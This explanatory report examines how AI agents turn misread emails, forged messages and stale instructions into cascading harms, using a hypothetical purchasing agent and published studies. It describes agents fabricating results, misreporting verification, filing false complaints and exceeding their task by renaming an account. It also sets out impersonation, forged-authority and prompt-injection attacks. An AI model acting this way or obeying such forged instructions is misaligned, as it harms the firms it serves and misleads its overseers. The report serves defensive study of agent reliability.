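# Failure cascades in autonomous AI agents: how misread emails, forged messages and outdated instructions grow into large harms

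## How an agent turns messages into actions, and what a failure cascade is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. Firms let agents read mail, keep notes, order goods, answer suppliers and pay invoices, often with nobody checking each step. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent with access to the ordering system and the bank account can turn the same mistake into a purchase. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* attributes the risk to the agent's ability to cause incidents directly through its own actions, which can result in financial loss. A failure cascade is a chain of mistakes in which one leads to the next. For example, an agent might write a wrong note, place a wrong order because of it, and pay the invoice before anyone at the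 firm has looked.

A hypothetical distributor of restaurant supplies has handed its purchasing to an agent. The agent reads the purchasing inbox every 30 minutes, orders stock, answers suppliers, and pays any invoice under $10,000 without approval. The owner must approve larger invoices. The purchasing manager, who used to do all this, now mostly does other work.

### From an email to an action

A language model takes in and produces only text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions such as opening a mailbox or sending money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness that builds the context, calls tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. The context is the text the model can see when it chooses its next action.

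Suppose a supplier emails the distributor that the 12-inch pans are back in stock at $18 each, in cases of six. The harness fetches the email and adds it to the context, alongside the firm's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and a record of what the agent has already done in this conversation. The model interprets the email and writes a request, in a fixed format, to look up how many pans the warehouse holds. The harness recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the answer to the context. The model then writes another request, to order ten cases. The harness passes the order to the supplier's system and adds the confirmation to the context. The model may then draft a reply to the supplier and save a note about the price. The round ends when the model requests no more tools.

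The model's only information about the state of the business is the text in its context, so a supplier's claim, the owner's instruction and the model's own earlier summary all reach it the same way, as text. The software that carries out the model's requests mostly checks their form. An ordering system will reject an order without a product code, but it will accept an order for 200 cases just as it accepts one for 20, unless someone has written a rule limiting the quantity.

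The $10,000 limit is a useful rule of that sort, but it applies to each invoice separately. Ten invoices for $9,000 each would all pass, and $90,000 would leave the account without any approval.

### Notes and scheduled tasks

An agent's context has a limited size, and each new conversation starts with a new context, so agents need somewhere to keep what they have learned. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) distinguishes the short-term context from long-term memory stores, which include summaries, documents the agent can retrieve, and outputs it has saved for later steps. The simplest store is a plain-text memory file that the model writes through a tool and the harness loads into a later context.

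Memory saves the agent from rereading a year of correspondence before each order, but it also replaces the original messages with a paraphrase. If the agent records the pans as "$18 per case" when the supplier wrote $18 each, the next order will start from that note, and the email that contradicts it may never enter the context again. Ordinary software protects stored data by checking that nobody has altered or damaged it. Wang and colleagues point out that this check does not catch such errors, because an item in an agent's memory can be intact and still wrong.

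Unlike a chatbot, an office agent also starts work without anyone asking. A scheduled task is an action or check that the harness starts at set times without a new human request. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, comes with a job called "Proactive check". By default it runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. At that pace, the distributor's agent runs the check 48 times a day, including weekends. The job waits until the agent is idle and sends its findings to the owner as a direct message. It skips its turn if the agent's checklist is explicitly empty, but runs if there is no checklist at all. An earlier name for the feature was "heartbeat", and users could add a file called HEARTBEAT.md to go with it.

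The input a model receives at the start of each run depends on the agent's design. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring instruction in Hermes, another agent system, that the harness inserts between turns as an ordinary user message in the same conversation, with its full history. Even a three-month-old instruction arrives in the same form as a request the owner typed a minute ago. Hermes also offers scheduled jobs that open a new, isolated session each time. A misunderstanding from Monday's conversation cannot carry over directly into one of these sessions, but it can still enter through a memory file or an order left in the purchasing system from that conversation.

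### Fault, error and failure

The difference between a fault, an error and a failure matters when describing a chain of events, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that most computer engineers still use. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

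In the case of the pans, the error is the line "$18 per case" in the memory file, which has not yet changed anything outside the agent. When stock runs low, the agent calculates that pans now cost $3 apiece, takes this for a bargain, and orders 50 cases instead of the usual ten. That order is the failure, because it is where the agent visibly does something it should not have done. The supplier bills $5,400 for 300 pans, where the agent expected $900. The agent can pay the invoice without asking because it is under $10,000.

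The fault is harder to pin down, and the definition allows for this with the word "adjudged". One could blame the model's reading, the supplier's offhand wording, or the firm for never having the agent compare a new price with the last one. Avižienis and colleagues explain how such faults combine. An outside fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the outside one do damage. A confusing email is harmless to a system that checks prices, so the distributor can protect itself by adding a check, even though it cannot control how its suppliers write.

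Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error becomes a failure depends on whether the system has redundancy that stops it and whether the system ever uses the affected part of its state. For example, the distributor might drop pans from its range before the next order, or a new price list might overwrite the note. Until one of these things happens, or the order goes out, the error is latent, meaning present but undetected.

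A fault can stay hidden for much of a run. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on research questions and none in a purchasing office. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A language model, Claude, labelled the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The general pattern of faults starting well before they become visible is less doubtful. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the fault traced in the study came before the step that people had marked as the decisive mistake.

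### When a failure becomes a cascade

The same terms describe how a failure spreads. Avižienis and colleagues observe that when one component fails, its failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it, and the sequence starts again there. The agent's oversized order is a purchasing failure and, for the warehouse, a fault. This fault becomes an error in the space plan and perhaps a failure when there is no room for a delivery of frozen food. The next component can also be a later step by the same agent. If another supplier offers pans at $15, the agent checks its note, concludes that it already pays $3, and turns the offer down.

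A failure cascade is a chain in which one error causes further errors or harmful actions, so that the total harm exceeds that of the first error alone. One large mistaken payment is not a cascade if nothing follows from it. Ten wrong orders that come from separate misreadings of ten emails are not a cascade either, even if the same weakness in the model explains them all; Avižienis and colleagues would speak of related faults with a common cause. Correcting one of those orders would leave the other nine wrong, whereas correcting the first error in a cascade early enough prevents the rest. The severity of a cascade depends largely on the fan-out, the average number of further errors that one error causes in other agents or tasks, and on the detection delay, the time from the first harmful action until someone able to stop the agent notices.

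A single agent with a memory and a timer seems able to produce a cascade on its own. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes chain reactions that run through one agent's planning, memory, execution and feedback loops, including faults that persist in its saved state. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a narrower view. It treats a lone agent's wrong output as an isolated error and describes cascades only in systems of agents, where the error can spread silently and its consequences often grow at each step.

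Wang and colleagues also describe a recorded run from an experiment in a simulated software company, in which a chain of errors formed inside a single agent. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. The agent never checked whether Alex had received the question, and its false belief that Alex had was enough to keep it idle, without any other agent passing the error along.

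Cascading failures are much older than AI agents. On 14 August 2003 a few power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut off, their load moved to other lines, those shut off in turn, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are prone to disaster because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that there is no slack in which to intervene. An agent that orders, receives an invoice and pays without a pause is tightly coupled in this sense. But while a grid passes on a physical load that instruments can measure, an agent passes on a statement, which is easy to copy and can sit in a file for weeks before it does any damage. Perrow also reserved the term "system accident" for several failures that interact unexpectedly, whereas in many agent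 cascades a single error passes through a sequence of steps that anyone could have mapped out beforehand.

### OWASP's entry on cascading failures

On 9 December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of software security risks, published a Top 10 for agents, developed with more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). Cascading failures are the eighth entry (ASI08). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes them as "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, elsewhere defines the entry as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across interlinked agents, "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". In his hypothetical example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, the defence agents downstream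 accept the alert as authoritative, and together they shut down the organisation's own systems.

ASI08 covers how a defect spreads, which SC Media, reporting on the list, describes as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact. Other entries on the list cover ways for a defect to get in, such as poisoned memory or spoofed messages between agents. According to *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, a problem falls under ASI08 when it spreads across agents, sessions or domains, and under another entry when it is confined to one compromised agent or input.

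A hypothetical case from the lesson shows why the separation matters in practice. A data feed changes its units, so a planning agent for a cloud platform reads processor use as 3% to 8% when the true figures are 30% to 80%. The agent stores the conclusion that the firm is wasting capacity, and other agents cut the capacity. Repairing the feed removes the first defect, and restoring the servers undoes the visible damage. But the conclusion is still in memory, so the agent will propose the same cuts at its next planning cycle.

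The list offers less evidence that cascades happen than its tone suggests. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical", but they give named cases for only six, and ASI08, the entry on cascading failures, is not one of them.

A failure cascade does not need an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events and separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers had only shown to be possible. In 92 of the records, no adversary triggered the event, and 87 of those 92 involved actual harm. These records include single mistakes as well as chains of failures. Because the registry contains only what someone chose to publish, Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from it.

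An error can enter the distributor's agent in three ways. The agent can misread a genuine email, as it did with the price of the pans. Someone can send it a forged message, which is one whose claimed sender or authority is false. The forged message may also contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Or the agent can keep following an outdated instruction after the facts or wishes behind it have changed. This sometimes happens because a long context was shortened into a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary left out the correction.

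## Misread emails

A misread email is a genuine message from which the agent draws a wrong conclusion. Nobody is trying to deceive the agent, and the harness has delivered the text correctly.

### How a question becomes an order

Suppose a supplier writes to the restaurant-supply distributor: "Would you take 500 of the 10-inch skillets if we held the price at $14?" The distributor usually buys 40 at a time. Its purchasing agent misreads the question as the last step of a deal the two sides have already made. The mistake is still easy to correct, because the email is in the agent's context and rereading it would show that the supplier was only asking.

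The agent then saves a note: "500 skillets at $14, confirmed." The note omits the question mark and doesn't name anyone who confirmed the order, so a later reader, human or machine, can't tell that it is an interpretation.

The next morning, a scheduled check loads the note into a new context, but not the email. The agent looks for the order in the purchasing system, doesn't find it, concludes that somebody forgot to enter it, and enters it. When the supplier writes again to ask whether there is any interest, the agent replies that the order is confirmed.

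The reply passes the mistake on to the supplier, and whether it binds the firm is a legal question. The supplier ships 500 skillets and bills $7,000, which is under the $10,000 limit. Many firms compare an invoice with the purchase order before they pay, but here the two match because the agent wrote the order from its own mistaken note. The firm would find the mistake only by checking the supplier's first email. The mistake is also harder to correct now, because the firm has to persuade the supplier to take back a truckload of skillets, when earlier it only had to reread one message.

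### What agents misread

Email replies usually include the earlier messages below the new text. Unless the harness separates them, the model receives old and new text in one block. If a supplier writes "That works for us" above an earlier email containing a price list from March, the model may order at a price the supplier withdrew months ago.

In the skillet case, the agent mistook a question for a decision. An agent can also miss that a plain statement calls for action. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated software company where another language model played the colleagues. One agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next, and Alex recommended Chen Xinyi on the frontend team. The agent considered the task finished and never contacted Chen.

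Units and currencies cause trouble because writers leave out what seems obvious to them. The pans at "$18" were one example, and a supplier in Toronto who quotes "$14" may mean Canadian dollars. Dates can also be ambiguous. In *Understanding Chatbot-mediated Task Management* (2018), a study of people who assigned tasks through a chatbot, 29% of the dates and times in their messages were ambiguous (one user wrote "Before tomorrow morning"), and 60% of the users wrote at least one ambiguous date. When the message itself is ambiguous, even a better model can only notice the ambiguity and then ask, or look for the answer elsewhere. Relative dates also go out of date when an agent saves them in its notes. "Delivery tomorrow" is correct when the agent writes it on Monday, but an agent that loads the note on Wednesday will expect the goods on Thursday.

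In the same study, about 40% of the users had trouble because they forgot to type "@" before a colleague's name, so the chatbot didn't recognise it as a name. Current language models don't need the symbol, but they still have to identify which person the writer means when two colleagues are called Alex.

### Requests from people without authority

An agent can understand a message and still misjudge whether the sender has the authority to decide the matter. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, tested this in a simulated team chat. The agent promises a colleague to do something, such as place an order, once a condition holds, and later someone cancels the request. Under the experiment's rules, only the colleague who received the promise, anyone that colleague has named to decide, or anyone the firm's policy authorises may cancel. Six models each went through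 1,080 scripted episodes.

Without a written policy, the larger models tended to accept a cancellation from anyone. When a colleague with no authority over a promise directly cancelled it, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%, mostly without asking anyone. Part of this is forgetting or confusion, since the two models also dropped 17% and 31%, respectively, of the promises that nobody had cancelled. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after the person entitled to cancel it had directly done so. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then, a few turns later, acted as if it had never received it.

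For a purchasing agent, the most worrying result involves cancelled requests. When someone with authority over a request cancelled it and someone without that authority then told the agent to go ahead, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%. At the distributor, this could happen if the purchasing manager turned down the skillets and a warehouse worker copied on the thread then wrote, "we could use these, go ahead".

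The models did little better with second-hand reports. When a colleague told the agent that the person entitled to cancel had done so, four of the six models checked with that person in at most 10% of runs, and the best model did so in 44%.

A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a request raised the share of cases that the larger models handled correctly, from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. The policy did not help models that lose track of what has happened. With it, gpt-6-luna carried out cancelled promises in 49% of runs, up from 21% without it. A ledger, which is a list of promises and their current status that the agent keeps for itself, did help. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

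The distributor's note about the skillets left out who had asked about them and whether anyone at the firm had decided. Had it read "supplier asked about 500 skillets; nobody at the firm has decided", there would have been no missing order to enter at the next morning's check. The messages in the experiment were short and scripted, though, and an agent that misreads a message will copy the mistake into the ledger.

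### How long a misreading stays hidden

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, which give some idea of what happens after an agent gets something wrong. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and filled in a form with 38 fields. The fields included the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the steps through which the error spread, any evidence against it, and how the agents responded. Claude had to cite a specific step or line for each event so that a reader could check it.

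In ten runs, the failure began with misreading in the narrow sense, when an agent misread or dropped an observation that was in its input. More often, the agent had adequate information and made a wrong decision (40 runs) or fabricated something, such as a lookup it had never performed (25 runs). In the other 20 runs, the failure began with garbled handoffs between agents, faulty tools, defective task descriptions or, once, a fault in an outside system.

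The misreadings took longer to surface, however. The visible symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with 5 steps after a fabrication and 6 after a wrong decision. Wang and colleagues explain that agents usually accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns but tend to carry a misread observation further. Ten cases are too few to give the difference much weight.

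Most faults entered early enough to leave plenty of time to notice them. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), at least one agent had the evidence in its input but no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

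These percentages cover only failed runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself will often succeed, and successful runs aren't counted. Across all runs, the share in which agents ignore contradicting evidence is therefore probably lower than 88%.

Noticing a problem did not lead to a full repair either. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and the agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of the responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. For example, the supplier might write back in surprise at an order for 500 skillets, and the distributor's agent might respond by sending the order again.

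Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have observed each error and reached the part of the system it affected. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | How it works | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A separate checker reads evidence that the agent did not use | 74% |
| Task contract | The goal, limits and permissions are fixed before work starts | 67% |
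| Check against the environment | The agent looks up the real state of affairs before acting on a belief | 43% |
| Stall rule | The harness stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 40% |
| Provenance | Each stored fact keeps a record of its source | 38% |
| Human review | A person examines proposed actions and the evidence for them | 33% |
| Runtime policy | Fixed rules check each action before it happens | 32% |
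| Tests | A program checks the result against a known requirement | 21% |

An independent judge would have caught the skillet order if it had read the supplier's email, but not if it had read only the agent's note. Checking against the environment is less certain to help. The distributor's agent looked in the purchasing system and found no order. This was evidence against its belief, but the agent treated the missing order as a clerical omission.

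Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

The study has serious limits as a guide to office work. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between Claude's labels and those of human annotators using the same form. The closest check uses older human labels, which mark the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's starting point fell within one step of that mark in 59% of them. The figures for controls are also judgments about records, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about what happens once a supplier has acted on a mistaken reply.

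Some failures that look like an agent's mistake have another cause. A text search of one set of 58 runs, done independently of Claude's labels, found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### The renamed account

The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" and waited 81 turns for a reply did change a shared system, the company chat. Xu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, briefly describe the episode as a fake shortcut in which the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat and renamed another user. Wang and colleagues checked the released record and found that the agent had renamed its own account.

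The agent opened the user administration page in its second browser action. Seven actions later, the directory showed two Alex Turners. The agent then guessed addresses for the code repository and the company wiki and tried two web searches, but none of these worked. Finally, it wrote "Hi Alex" in a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen.

Both mistakes were visible on screen, one as a duplicate name in the directory and the other in the conversation header. Comparing the intended recipient with the actual one would have caught the second. Wang and colleagues suggest two further controls: a rule against changing the directory in a task that only requires reading it, and a limit on identical waiting turns, after which the harness requests help. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not have undone the account's renaming, because that change was in the chat system. The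 model was Amazon Nova Pro, which Xu and colleagues tested in 2024, so the episode is better evidence of how such a chain forms than of how often current models produce one.

### A misread delivery date

An experiment with a simulated business shows more directly how an error from a misread email can spread. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged them $2 a day. Each agent ordered stock by emailing suppliers and told a second agent when to fill the machine. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies. Nine models ran the business five times each, for up to 2,000 messages per run.

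Most of the models had at least one run that failed in much the same way. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported that there was nothing to put in it. The agent could have recovered by waiting for the email announcing the delivery, or by checking the stock again in the evening.

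In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rule for ending the simulation early. The rule applied if an agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row, but the agent took it to mean ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent urgent messages to imaginary executives, and announced that the business had closed. The $2 fee continued because the business had not actually closed. Within the simulation, the agent wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report the charges as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It put the stolen amount at $24 and refused to go on trading, although it still had $476.

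Each step in this chain follows fairly sensibly from the one before. If the business really had closed, the fees would have been improper. By then, a reviewer who checked only whether the agent's latest message was consistent with its earlier ones would have found little wrong.

The same misreading could also lead an agent to make false claims against a supplier. In one run, a supplier sent an order worth $272.50, but Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50.

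The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, and the insurer reopened an investigation. The incident shows that an agent's complaint can create work for another company's staff, though it is not evidence of a misreading.

Backlund and Petersson found little sign of a link between such breakdowns and an agent's context filling up, which makes older messages drop out. Across the models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the context became full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point. In one of the rare recoveries, Gemini 2.0 Flash went back to an old delivery email more than 800 messages after declaring the business a failure. It noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to fill the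 machine, tried again, and made some sales.

Those models are now old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which designed it, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a variant in which three models ran competing machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition can hold down prices and sales, so this balance isn't directly comparable with the human estimate or with the $2,218 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged in the shorter original test.

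A bank balance also doesn't show whether newer models still mistake an expected delivery for a completed one. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent vending simulation, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model might misread as many emails as before but earn more because it recovers sooner. That would be an improvement for a firm, provided the agent recovers before it writes to the supplier.

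### Tests on realistic inboxes

Tests built around a mailbox more closely resemble the distributor's situation. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks, such as sorting messages into folders or arranging a meeting from an email thread. The mailbox held 65 invented messages, modelled on themes from the public archive of emails from Enron, the failed energy company. The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks.

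Almost none of the agent's failures looked like technical faults, since 99.7% of its requests to the email software went through without an error. A request can succeed and still retrieve the wrong message or file the right one in the wrong place. The distributor's records would show just as few errors on the day its own agent ordered 500 skillets.

Sonnet's performance varied widely by type of task. It passed eight of nine folder tasks, 36% of those classed as reading messages, and only two of the twelve that involved changing a calendar. It also did worse when tasks used more parts of the office software, passing 38% of those that used one part, such as email, and 17% of those that used three.

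The models read better than their low scores suggest. Thirty tasks referred to a different user from the one whose mailbox the agents could see, and others needed tools that the agents did not have. When Singh and colleagues set aside 54 tasks with these problems, Sonnet's pass rate fell to 28.3%, so missing access alone does not explain the result. But the mailbox also did not consistently show the effects of an agent's own actions. In one task the agent sorted some messages, listed the inbox again, created a second set of the same three folders, and continued until it ran out of turns. It may have planned badly, or it may have repeated the work because the mailbox still showed it as undone.

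Each configuration attempted each task only once, and the newest model in the comparison was GPT-5.5, which later models have surpassed. Singh and colleagues also don't count misreadings separately from other mistakes, such as stopping too early, so their pass rates don't measure how often an agent would mistake a supplier's question for an order.

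## Forged messages

An agent can understand an email correctly and still be deceived if the email is forged. Suppose an email reaches the restaurant-supply distributor under the owner's name, telling the purchasing agent to order $8,000 of fryer baskets from a new supplier before Friday. The wording is clear, and the amount is under the $10,000 limit. Whether the order is legitimate depends on whether the owner wrote the email, which the agent can't tell from the text alone.

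### How an agent decides who is speaking

Some clues to a sender's identity are much easier to fake than others. Senders can set their display name to anything. They can also fake an email address, because the basic protocol for sending email lets a server write any address on the "From" line. Chat platforms give each account a number that stays the same when the user picks a new name, and an impostor can't copy it without taking over the account. Tone is weak evidence, since a language model can imitate the owner's style from a few old emails. A claim in the message, such as "the owner has already approved this", is useless as evidence unless the agent can look up the approval.

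The model can detect a forged message only from the information that the harness puts in its context. If the harness passes on an email's display name and body but leaves out the sender's address, the model has to rely on the name and tone.

Mail servers commonly run three checks on incoming messages. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. A pass proves that the domain in the message's return address permitted that server to send it. But the return address, which is where undeliverable mail goes, can differ from the "From" line that a person or an agent reads.

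With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs a message with a private key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes. A pass proves that the message was signed with that domain's key and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signing domain can differ from the one on the "From" line.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks SPF and DKIM results against the domain on the "From" line. A message passes DMARC if it passes either SPF or DKIM for a matching domain. The domain's owner publishes a policy asking receivers to reject failing messages, treat them as suspicious, or deliver them as usual. A pass shows that the owner of the domain the reader sees authorized the message.

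SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't protect against hijacked accounts or look-alike domains. If a thief logs in to a supplier's real mailbox, the supplier's own servers send and sign the thief's message. A thief can also register a domain one letter away from the supplier's and set up all three checks for it. An agent that took a DMARC pass to mean that a message came from its supplier would accept both messages.

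### The changed display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 of what agents do with these clues. Twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break six agents running on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a memory made of text files, an email account, and access to Discord, a chat platform. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite any of their own files, including their operating instructions. Four of them, including one named Ash, used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with administrative control, and everyone else was a non-owner.

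A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent number did not match Chris's and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In this channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation, including the suspicion it had recorded. It relied on the display name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner. Ash followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

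The owner's permanent account number would have exposed the impostor in the second channel too. Ash had checked it once, but the harness left it to the model to decide whether to check again. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the number into the agent's standing instructions so that it is present in every conversation. They add that this works only within Discord, and that an agent dealing with people across several platforms may have no such stable number.

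After the two weeks, a researcher used the same impersonation to report an invented emergency and accuse a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. Within minutes, several participants were asking the researcher about it.

Many attempts failed. Ash refused to forge a sender's address, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless technical exercise. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to change a bank account number in stored emails, although a non-owner insisted the number was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis had access to correct it.

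Doug and Mira also turned away an impostor, but their reasoning was poor. A researcher emailed them from a personal address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents called this social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate them with a false story. They checked by asking Andy on Discord, and he replied that he was still himself. If the story had been true, the thief would have been answering from that account. The two agents then treated their agreement with each other as further confirmation, though both were relying on the same Discord account.

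Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures can happen, but they did not try to estimate how often, and they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which is that an agent should not serve several people and that strangers should not have direct access to its chat channels. A firm that followed the advice would have closed the private channel that the impostor used. But a purchasing agent cannot shut out all strangers, because new suppliers are strangers and anyone can email it.

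### The forged board documents

A sender can also use a real account but falsely claim authority. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal did this to an agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who supervised the machine, described the test in an article also published by To Vima. The AI company Anthropic proposed the test, and its partner Andon Labs installed the machine in mid-November 2025. The agent, named Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

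The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It followed its rules while only a few people had access, but nearly 70 journalists later joined the channel and began to bargain with it. One journalist made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

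For the second version, Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked for a while. Then the reporter Katherine Long sent Claudius a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also sent fake board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval power and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the news after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

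Seymour, the second agent, should have been a safeguard, but its only evidence about the board was what Claudius had relayed, and the forged minutes were meant to undermine Seymour's own authority. A human chief executive would at least have known whether the company had a board, but neither agent seems to have had a trusted list of directors to consult.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up. That may have contributed, though Backlund and Petersson found little sign that the two were linked in their simulated vending business. A full context also doesn't explain why a forged resolution would work, since an agent that remembers its instructions clearly could still believe that a board had overruled them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, said the model had fewer guardrails than the models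 Anthropic's customers use.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as an incident affecting the newspaper and Andon Labs. The case was an invited test with real money, and the participants were trying to cause trouble. An ordinary supplier would rarely spend hours doing the same, but someone who stood to gain $8,000 might.

### Instructions hidden in honest mail

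Sender checks don't detect a malicious instruction inside an email from a genuine sender. Suppose a supplier emails the distributor its new catalogue, but someone has tampered with the file to add an instruction to any AI that opens it. The email passes every check on the address because the supplier did send it. This is a prompt injection, and the agent's mistake is to treat part of a catalogue as a command. The forged order for fryer baskets has the opposite problem, because the owner is entitled to order them by email but didn't write that email.

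Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety test report published with the model in September, points out that attackers don't need to choose a victim. They can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that reads and obeys it. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives everything in its context as text. The harness can label parts as coming from the owner, a tool or an email, but the labels are text too. Ordinary software can strictly separate commands from data. A database, for instance, can accept a customer's name with a guarantee that it will never run the name as a command. A language model has only a trained tendency to follow some parts of its context and treat others as information. Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a structural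 feature of such systems, not a fixable bug.

In one study, an agent rejected all of a researcher's crude attempts to manipulate it. The researcher tried instructions disguised by encoding, instructions inside an image, false configuration messages and more than 14 variations on invented markers of authority.

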